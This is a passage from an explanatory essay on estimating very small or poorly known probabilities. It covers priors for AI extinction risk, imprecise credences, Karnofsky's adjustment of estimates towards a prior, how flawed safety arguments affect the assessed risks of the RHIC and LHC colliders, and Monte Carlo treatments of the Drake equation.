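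Cowen may be counting possibilities, but some are more specific than others and shouldn't get the same probability. For example, the aliens on the starship might want to study us, or their religion might require them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. Alexander also rejects treating a danger as zero until someone proves it. He recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and told the public that there was no evidence that it did.

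Alexander assigns a probability of 50% to a claim someone knows nothing about, such as that bloxors are greeblic, and says anyone with a different number has to present a specific case for it. This is the principle of indifference again, and it has long been disputed. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of 1/2 to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". Keynes asked whether Jevons would have said the same of "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube", and whether someone who knows no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic. The logician George Boole had held that complete ignorance corresponds to no definite number, and represented it by 0/0.

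The 50% answer also has the same problem as the coloured book example. Extinction, permanent dictatorship and lasting prosperity can't all have a prior probability of 50% if they exclude one another. So 50% is not a neutral default that Cowen has to argue down from. Alexander puts extinction at 33%, which he attributes to having thought about the question a lot. He needs specific arguments for that figure as much as he would for a lower one.

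Cowen is right that specific outcomes need more support than vague ones. "AI kills everyone" can't be more probable than "AI does serious harm", which includes it. But a broad outcome can be likely even if every detailed story about it is unlikely. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. The chance of extinction is 0.1% if humanity dies out in one of them and 30% if it dies out in 300. Cowen's agnosticism is compatible with both, and choosing between them requires arguments about AI.

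Two of Cowen's points stand up better. If gloomy stories are easier to write, their number is weak evidence, though we still don't know how far to discount them. Cowen also argues that stopping AI would not preserve the calm of recent decades, because that calm is ending anyway. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% with AI and 4% without it should decide whether to stop AI based on the difference of one percentage point. This is a good argument about what to do, but it is not a reason to lower the 5% estimate.

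### Ranges instead of single credences

Some philosophers agree with Boole that ignorance does not correspond to a number. Norton gives the example of two coins about which nothing is known. If the evidence does not distinguish between the outcomes, then "exactly one head" deserves the same support as "heads on the first coin only" and "heads on the second coin only". Probabilities can't express this unless all three are zero, because the probability of exactly one head is the sum of the other two.

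A more common proposal is to use many probabilities at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's state of belief to a committee. Each member has ordinary credences and updates them as usual, and the person's imprecise credence is the range of the members' opinions.

Imprecise credences can explain choices that no single credence can. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Some people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. Someone with imprecise credences can assign red a probability of one third and blue a range from zero to two thirds. If they also dislike betting on unknown chances, they will make both choices.

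A range of probabilities can also settle some practical questions. Suppose the three members of a committee assign a disaster probabilities of 50%, 7.2% and 3.6%, the means for three of the priors in the table. If the disaster would cost $100 million, all three would pay $3 million to rule it out, and none would pay $60 million. They would disagree about paying $10 million, so the range alone doesn't settle that case.

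*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) opposes imprecise credences but illustrates their appeal with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. Elga quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who holds that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, and the philosopher James Joyce, who says the proper response to incomplete evidence is to refrain from assigning precise probabilities.

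Elga objects that nobody has explained how a person with such a range should act. Suppose you know you will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single credence that the object is toothpaste would turn down bet A only if that credence were at least 60%, and bet B only if it were at most 40%, so they would never turn down both. But someone whose credence is 10% to 80% could regard each bet as optional and turn down both, giving up the guaranteed $5.

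One response is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to justify valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. One natural defence is to compare plans that cover both bets. Turning down both bets is worse than taking both, whatever the stranger pulls out, so a person who plans ahead can rule out turning down both without settling on a single credence.

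The dispute matters to people who give money or time to reduce distant risks. If their credences are wide enough, the good and bad effects of an action may be so uncertain that they have no impartial reason to prefer it to any other. Vasco Grilo dismissed this worry in a July 2026 forum post named after Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, because he agrees with Elga that credences should be precise.

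Another objection is that learning something can widen a range, which is called dilation. Suppose the stranger peeks at the next object, tosses a fair coin out of sight, and says truthfully, "Either the coin landed heads and the object is toothpaste, or it landed tails and it isn't." Your credence in heads was 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads exactly when the object is toothpaste, so your credence in heads becomes 10% to 80%, the same as your credence in toothpaste. If the stranger had said the opposite, it would have become 20% to 90%. You could therefore predict that your credence would become vaguer whatever you heard. A defender can reply that the vagueness is appropriate, because the coin's result is now linked to a question you know little about.

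Wide ranges can also narrow slowly. Take the two hypotheses from the start of the report, that a disaster has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 or one in a million. If your credence in the more dangerous one runs from 10% to 90%, a century without a disaster shifts the range only to about 9% to 89%. If the committee includes every possible opinion, the range stays at 0% to 100% however many disaster-free years follow.

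Ranges are also hard to score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best only by reporting what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no such rule exists for ranges. A tournament therefore can't reward honest ranges in the same way as honest single probabilities.

### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

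Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests another way to handle thin evidence in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His method keeps a single number but moves a poorly supported estimate towards what one would have expected without it. For example, he says most people would trust a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars less than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

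When the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the yearly risks of comparable dangers centre on one in a million, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and a rough calculation puts a new danger at 1%. If the calculation's error has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the adjusted risk has a median of about one in 160,000 and a mean of about one in 19,000. If that standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, the median is about one in 630.

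Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people otherwise. He concludes that a more extravagant threat should get less weight, even though a 0.01% chance that the threat is real might seem to justify paying if the number of people is large enough. His prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the stranger's demand implies that paying has a value of *X*, and the error in that figure also has a standard deviation of *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). That is 0.099 when *X* is 10, but only 0.01 when *X* is 100.

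Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agrees with the general approach, by which someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But Ord thinks a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for cases like the mugger's. A normal prior treats very large values as practically impossible. A prior with a fat tail would give extreme claims more weight, and evidence about ordinary actions does little to show which shape is right.

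Karnofsky also criticises people who take rough estimates at face value because they say their prior is uninformative. They nearly always know something relevant, if only from the results of their own past actions. Karnofsky grants that any prior depends on a debatable choice of comparable cases, and prefers an openly stated intuition to a formula that leaves out most of what a person knows. This approach makes the best sense of Cowen's demand for a more convincing case. If past technologies are a fair comparison, the prior for extinction is low, and speculative arguments should move it only a little. But someone who prefers Alexander's comparison with successor species will start from a high prior, and the same approach will keep their credence high.

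GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* makes the related argument that people should hesitate more over a 50% estimate based on uncertain reasoning than over a well-supported one. For a single bet, this makes sense only if the less certain estimate has not yet been adjusted towards a prior.

The adjustment also raises estimates that are suspiciously low. Suppose a biologist's prior for a pandemic starting in a given laboratory centres on one in 10,000 a year, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The biologist then reads Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion and thinks its error has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The adjusted median is about one in 200,000, more than 100,000 times Fouchier's figure.

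## Safety calculations and the chance that the calculation is wrong

Pulling Fouchier's figure towards a prior assumes that the figure is inaccurate but still informative. A safety calculation can also fail completely, for example because it leaves out a physical process, and its result is then almost no guide to the risk. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg work out how much the chance of such a failure matters when the calculated risk is tiny.

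### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. The calculation gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The credence someone needs is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

This is the same sum as for the reactor with a possible hidden flaw, except that the flaw is now in the calculation. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and one in 1,000 arguments that look as solid as the report's has a serious flaw. The credence in the catastrophe then depends on how likely it is if the argument is flawed.

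| Risk if the argument is flawed | Credence in the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | One in 10,000 |
| 1% | One in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | One in a million |
| One in a million | One in 500 million |
| Zero | Just under one in a billion |

Ord and colleagues use 0.1% as an example, which makes the credence a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the explanation would almost certainly be a flaw in the argument rather than a one-in-a-billion accident.

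A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. But a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, as the last row shows, while it could rise by far more. The correction is small for ordinary risks. If the report's figure had been 10%, a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### How often arguments are flawed

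Ord and colleagues look first at retractions. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in the medical database MEDLINE. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower limit. But some retractions are for misconduct, and physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

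They divide flaws into three kinds. First, the background theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Second, the theory can be right but the model built from it can leave out something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Third, the calculation can contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

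An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

For the last factor, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which about 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, even though lives depended on them. They suggest one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts. This extrapolates from nurses to physicists, who have months to check their work. Still, the true error rate would have to be many orders of magnitude lower for a one-in-a-billion result to be safe to take at face value.

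These error rates include many harmless mistakes, so the estimates of P(not *A*) and P(*X*|not *A*) have to use the same definition of a flaw. If every slip counts as a flaw, P(not *A*) should be high but P(*X*|not *A*) should be low, because most slips don't change the conclusion.

### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before the collider opened, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) examined three ways it might destroy the Earth.

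One was a black hole that would swallow the planet. They calculated that gravity in the collisions would be at least 10<sup>22</sup> times too weak to create one. Another was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything. To estimate this risk, they relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been colliding at high energies throughout the history of the universe. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened where we would have noticed the result. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so the risk is at most about 2 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

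The third danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. It could consume the Earth only if such matter were stable in bulk, small lumps lasted long enough, their charge was negative and so attracted nuclei, and the collisions could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

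Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the Moon argument. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which would probably break up before it could do harm, whereas RHIC might produce slow ones. So they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common, and from this they derived an upper limit on the chance of disaster of two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. They concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

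In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both groups interpreted their limits. At a risk of two in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years is 63%. Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population to get the expected deaths over RHIC's planned ten years. The limit from Dar and colleagues allows up to 120, and nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill that many people. The most cautious limit from Jaffe and colleagues, about one in 100,000, allows 60,000.

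The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A later version dropped the phrase after Kent complained. Kent later guessed how the confusion arose. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's chance of having survived would be about *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>, which makes its survival sound like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that small.

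Kent's arithmetic is right, but the 120 deaths are an upper bound, not a forecast. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is correct. Jaffe and colleagues had always considered the theoretical case sufficient, and they base their argument on it in their revised version. They add that no limit can be put on the risk if critics may assume physics as unfavorable as they like.

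Ord and colleagues consider even the limit too optimistic, because Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach it. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, over a million times the yearly risk it was meant to establish. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the earlier reasoning, which had ignored the fact that observers can only live on planets that have survived.

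### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, revived the worry about black holes. In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Johnson (2009) traces how the case for safety changed. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers called a collider powerful enough to pose even a remote risk from black holes "a pipe dream". Two years later, physicists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. A CERN panel accepted this possibility in 2003, but said the black holes would evaporate almost instantly by emitting Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had supported the theory, co-wrote a paper that called the radiation's existence an open question. Unruh later told a reporter that physics would have to be very weird for black holes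 not to evaporate.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if microscopic black holes made at the LHC were stable. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not enough to show that they would be harmless, because black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that electrically neutral ones could pass straight through the planet. The LHC's two beams collide head-on, so some black holes made there might be slow enough to remain in the Earth.

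Giddings and Mangano found that the danger from a trapped black hole depends on the number of dimensions. With seven or more, counting time, it would take billions of years to grow dangerous. With five or six it could grow much faster, so they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes that cosmic rays would create. In the five-dimensional case, these black holes would have destroyed any white dwarf of about the Sun's mass within a few thousand years, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Neutron stars provide a further check, though it relies on more assumptions about what cosmic rays are made of. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

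According to Johnson, the claims became stronger as the work moved up through CERN. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues wrote in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that the black holes "present no conceivable danger", and noted that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. CERN stated on its public website that there were no reasons for concern. None of these later statements added evidence to justify the stronger wording.

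The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised two objections to Giddings and Mangano's analysis in 2008. One used a different model of how black holes behave, and Giddings and Mangano replied to it within three weeks. The other was that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through white dwarfs, and Johnson found no reply to it. Sokolov and Pshirkov's *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) gives a similar analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

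Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the LHC's risk, without estimating that risk themselves. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the acceptable probability of a disaster that kills all 6.5 billion people is about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

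### The risk if the argument is flawed

That conclusion is one-sided, because assuming a risk above 0.15% also needs an argument. A flaw in the safety argument removes a reason for thinking the collider is safe, but it isn't evidence that the collider is dangerous. P(*X*|not *A*) should be roughly the probability someone would assign to *X* if nobody had made the argument, adjusted for whatever the flaw would reveal.

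Jaffe and colleagues argue that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray limits do not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Even without those limits, a disaster still requires all four conditions. If each has a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is one in 10,000. If each has a 1% chance, it is one in 100 million. With a one-in-10,000 chance that the cosmic-ray argument is flawed, this adds 65 expected deaths in the first case and 0.0065 in the second. Most of the disagreement about safety is therefore about how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed, which the safety calculation does not address.

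Flawed arguments often have true conclusions. When Tegmark and Bostrom filled the gap they had found, they got a limit of one in a trillion a year, lower than the one from Dar and colleagues. Kent's paper misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two until 2015, but the error did not affect its criticism. The changes in the safety case for the LHC show that experts can be too confident in a particular argument. They are much weaker evidence that the collider was dangerous, because each new argument supported the conclusion that it was safe.

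The formula also applies to calculations that predict disaster. Suppose a model gives a 99.99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The credence in catastrophe is then 90%, and the chance of escape rises from one in 10,000 to about one in ten. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) distinguishes the confidence a model produces from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the model being wrong. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent better than 999,999,999 chances in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and the challenger would then have a 30% chance of winning, the challenger's overall chance is 0.3%.

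### Adding independent arguments

A second argument for safety can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the second is flawed in 10% of the cases where the first is, that chance rises to one in 10,000.

Kent warns that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC are not independent, because the cosmic-ray limits also rest on theoretical assumptions. For the LHC, one such connection strengthens the safety case. A black hole would lose its electric charge through a process that relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles failed, the black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably stay charged. Any charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival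 suggests that they are harmless. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments in this way.

Mangano co-wrote both the white dwarf study and the CERN review that relied on it, so the review was only a partial check. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses the risk. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also calls for a devil's advocate, because scientists ordinarily ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right, which is unsafe when the Earth is at stake.

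If several safety arguments could share an error, adding more of them can lower the estimated risk only so far. Suppose three arguments each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe if all three fail is 0.1%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about one in a trillion. If there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of an error common to all three, the probability rises to about one in 100 million, and a fourth argument with the same weakness would barely change it.

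### How small a credence can be

A credence can still be smaller than the rate at which people make mistakes. A lottery player can be confident that a given ticket has about one chance in 14 million of winning, although the chance of having misunderstood the draw is far higher. If the draw were rigged, the player would have no reason to think it favoured those particular numbers, so the probability of winning would still be tiny.

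Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* answers the same objection about AI by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A collider falls between the pencil and AI, because physicists have described specific ways it could cause a disaster, but each requires several unlikely things to be true.

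This makes some proposed safety standards very hard to meet. Kent starts from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of an accident that kills a handful of people should be below one in a million. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year for a global catastrophe, or one in 10<sup>22</sup> if future generations count. If a safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, meeting even the looser limit requires that the yearly risk of catastrophe be no more than one in 100 billion if the argument is flawed. Only further arguments could support that figure, and these could also be flawed.

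*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black hole disaster at the LHC. That may be a fair figure for the risk if the physics is right, but a credence that low must also account for the chance that it is wrong. Even if the chance of a relevant flaw were one in a million, the risk given that flaw would have to be below 10<sup>−34</sup>.

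Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the answer is one in a million still gives a credence of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

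## Simulation of the Drake equation with uncertain factors

Accounting for the chance that an argument is flawed addresses one large source of uncertainty, but a calculation may also multiply many uncertain numbers. A Monte Carlo simulation can vary all of them at once. The best-known example simulates the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, and people have also used it to argue about whether humanity will survive.

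### The equation and the missing aliens

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake had to organise a meeting in Green Bank, West Virginia, on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake recalls wanting to understand what governs the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. The seven quantities he wrote down became the meeting's agenda. Their product is *N*, the average number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect at any one time:

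*N* = *R* × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *n*<sub>e</sub> × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub> × *L*

The table explains each factor and gives the range that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, later used for it.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | New stars in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| *f*<sub>p</sub> | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
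| *n*<sub>e</sub> | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| *f*<sub>l</sub> | Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to 1 |
| *f*<sub>i</sub> | Fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| *f*<sub>c</sub> | Fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| *L* | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

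The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying this rate by *L* gives the number present at any one time. Similarly, if 30 people enter a shop every hour and each stays for ten minutes, the shop has five customers on average.

The journalist Nadia Drake (2021) reports in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* that only the rate of star formation was even roughly known in 1961. Astronomers have since found that the average star has at least one planet, and that the galaxy may hold 300 million Earth-like worlds. The SETI League notes little progress on the other factors. The Green Bank participants assumed that life and intelligence would arise on every suitable planet, and concluded that there were probably between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations. Frank Drake's own guess was around 10,000, though it changed each time he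 thought about it.

For decades, people filled in the equation with one best guess per factor. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of these estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 civilisations to 100 million, with 64% above 100. Yet nobody has detected any aliens. This conflict became known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" in 1950.

Many proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox suppose that civilisations hide or destroy themselves. To explain why we have detected none, almost every civilisation would have to do so. If there would otherwise be a million civilisations and 99% destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain.

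### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as known values. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average and a 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup> chance of having none. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no civilisations 21.45% of the time.

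The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the factors are independent. But *N* is below nine in half of the random draws and below one in a quarter. The average is still 100 because a minority of draws have hundreds or thousands of civilisations.

For a given *N*, the chance that the galaxy is empty is very close to *e*<sup>−*N*</sup>. That is 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup> when *N* is 100, but 37% when *N* is 1 and 99% when *N* is 0.01. The overall chance of an empty galaxy is the average of *e*<sup>−*N*</sup> over all draws, and about nine-tenths of it comes from draws where *N* is below 1. Averaging *N* first, to get 100, and then calculating *e*<sup>−100</sup> loses their contribution. This is the same mistake as averaging two experts' failure rates before working out how long an institution will last.

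### Two estimates for the real equation

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation in two ways. One used the published guesses as a measure of how uncertain researchers are as a group. They picked a published value at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The mean of *N* was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below 1.

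They treat the share of results below 1 as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, since averaging *e*<sup>−*N*</sup> gives almost the same answer. For the whole observable universe, which contains a vast number of galaxies, they use the share of results below 10<sup>−10</sup>, which was 10%.

Recombining published guesses measures how much researchers disagree, which isn't the same as uncertainty because they could all share the same mistake. Some of the low values are also poor evidence. For example, one of the lowest figures for life and intelligence is the chance that humans would evolve in exactly their present form. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much the result depended on which estimates were in the collection. The probability that we are alone ranged from 27% to 52% for the galaxy and from 0.2% to 20% for the observable universe.

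For their other method, they used their own judgement of the scientific evidence. They gave six of the factors log-uniform distributions over the ranges in the table and treated the origin of life separately. The mean of *N* was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

### How much depends on the origin of life

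The fraction of habitable planets where life starts at least once, *f*<sub>l</sub>, is 1 − *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is the expected number of times life starts on a planet while conditions are suitable. Sandberg and colleagues break *k* into the time available, the volume of suitable material, and the rate at which life starts per unit of each. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, and the volume by at least 20, because the right chemistry might occur throughout an ocean or only in a thin film near a hot vent.

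The rate is far more uncertain. If the first living system had to assemble by chance, the rate would fall exponentially with the system's size, and nobody knows how large it had to be. Sandberg and colleagues compare this to protein folding. A moderately large protein that folded at random would need more than 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe to reach the right shape. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to, but there was no evolution before life. Some unknown process may or may not have sped up the assembly of the first living system in a similar way.

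The simulation uses a log-normal distribution for *k*, with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. As a result, *f*<sub>l</sub>, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, falls between 1% and 99% in only about 2% of the draws. In roughly half of the draws, life starts on nearly every habitable planet, and in most of the rest it starts on almost none.

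The 52% mostly reflects this even split. Widening the distribution further could not raise it above about 55%. Raising the median of *k* by ten orders of magnitude would lower it only to about 45%, because that is a small shift in such a wide distribution. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41%.

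The software company Lumina rebuilt the model and got 48% instead of 52%, but could not explain the difference. A likely cause is that Lumina's formula applies the standard deviation of 50 to the natural logarithm of *k*, which amounts to about 22 orders of magnitude and would be enough to produce the lower figure. When Lumina drew the time, volume and rate separately, it got 84%.

Lumina considers the range for the origin of life implausibly wide and therefore also tested milder assumptions. Fixing *f*<sub>l</sub> at 16% gives a 17% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a distribution for *f*<sub>l</sub> with a mean of 9% gives 23%. Even if life started on every habitable planet, the ranges for the other six factors would give about 10%. It is therefore a reasonable possibility that we are alone, even without an extreme assumption about the origin of life.

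The result for the observable universe is much less secure. If the other six factors all take their lowest values, their product is one in 100,000. *N* can then fall below 10<sup>−10</sup> only if *f*<sub>l</sub> is also below one in 100,000, and with typical values for the other factors, *f*<sub>l</sub> has to be far lower. The 38% therefore depends on how much probability is given to extremely small values of *f*<sub>l</sub>. If life starts on at least 1% of habitable planets, the chance is zero under this model.

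Sandberg and colleagues' argument doesn't require random assembly to be a likely origin of life. Chemists might object that random assembly is a poor guide to the rate because early life probably relied on catalysts we haven't discovered. But if someone gives only 10% credence to life being extremely rare, and otherwise assumes it starts everywhere, the chance of an empty galaxy is still about 19%.

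Another objection is that *f*<sub>l</sub> has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit above zero, so extra uncertainty can easily push it down. Suppose biologists think of a new way that life might start. This should make life more probable, but if they treat it only as another source of uncertainty, they may extend the range downwards. They should also move the centre of the distribution up.

### Other priors for the frequency of life

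The physicist Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion from a simpler prior. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) summarises his argument. There are around 10<sup>21</sup> rocky planets in the observable universe, so it probably contains other intelligent life if the chance of intelligence per planet is above 10<sup>−21</sup>. Under a log-uniform prior with a floor of 10<sup>−100</sup>, only 21 of the 100 orders of magnitude are above 10<sup>−21</sup>, so the chance of other intelligent life is about 21%. With a floor of 10<sup>−1,000</sup>, it is about 2%. Tegmark saw no reason to choose any particular floor, and concluded that we are probably alone.

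Lacki objects that without a sensible floor, no evidence could change this conclusion. Physics suggests that the observable universe can be in only a limited number of states, which would put the floor near 10 to the power of −10<sup>122</sup>. The prior chance that we are not alone would then be roughly one in 10<sup>121</sup>. Even an apparently clear alien signal would more likely be a hoax or a hallucination.

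Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, ten conditions give a chance of one in 1,024 and 100 give about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Lacki gives each order of magnitude of the number of conditions the same weight, so 10 to 100 conditions are as likely as 1,000 to 10,000. This "log log" prior still allows for extremely small chances but gives more weight to large ones. It gives an 18% chance of other intelligent life in the observable universe, or between 1.4% and 47% under different assumptions about the floor and how many times intelligence can arise on one planet.

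*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) reduces the Drake equation to one ratio, the rate at which civilisations appear at an empty site divided by the rate at which they disappear from an occupied one. If the ratio is *r*, the fraction of occupied sites settles at *r*/(1 + *r*). A log-uniform prior for *r* makes that fraction most likely to be close to 0 or 1. Jaynes used a similar example in which someone drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in almost all of them or almost none, because dissolving in half would require conditions in the room to be close to the threshold at which it dissolves.

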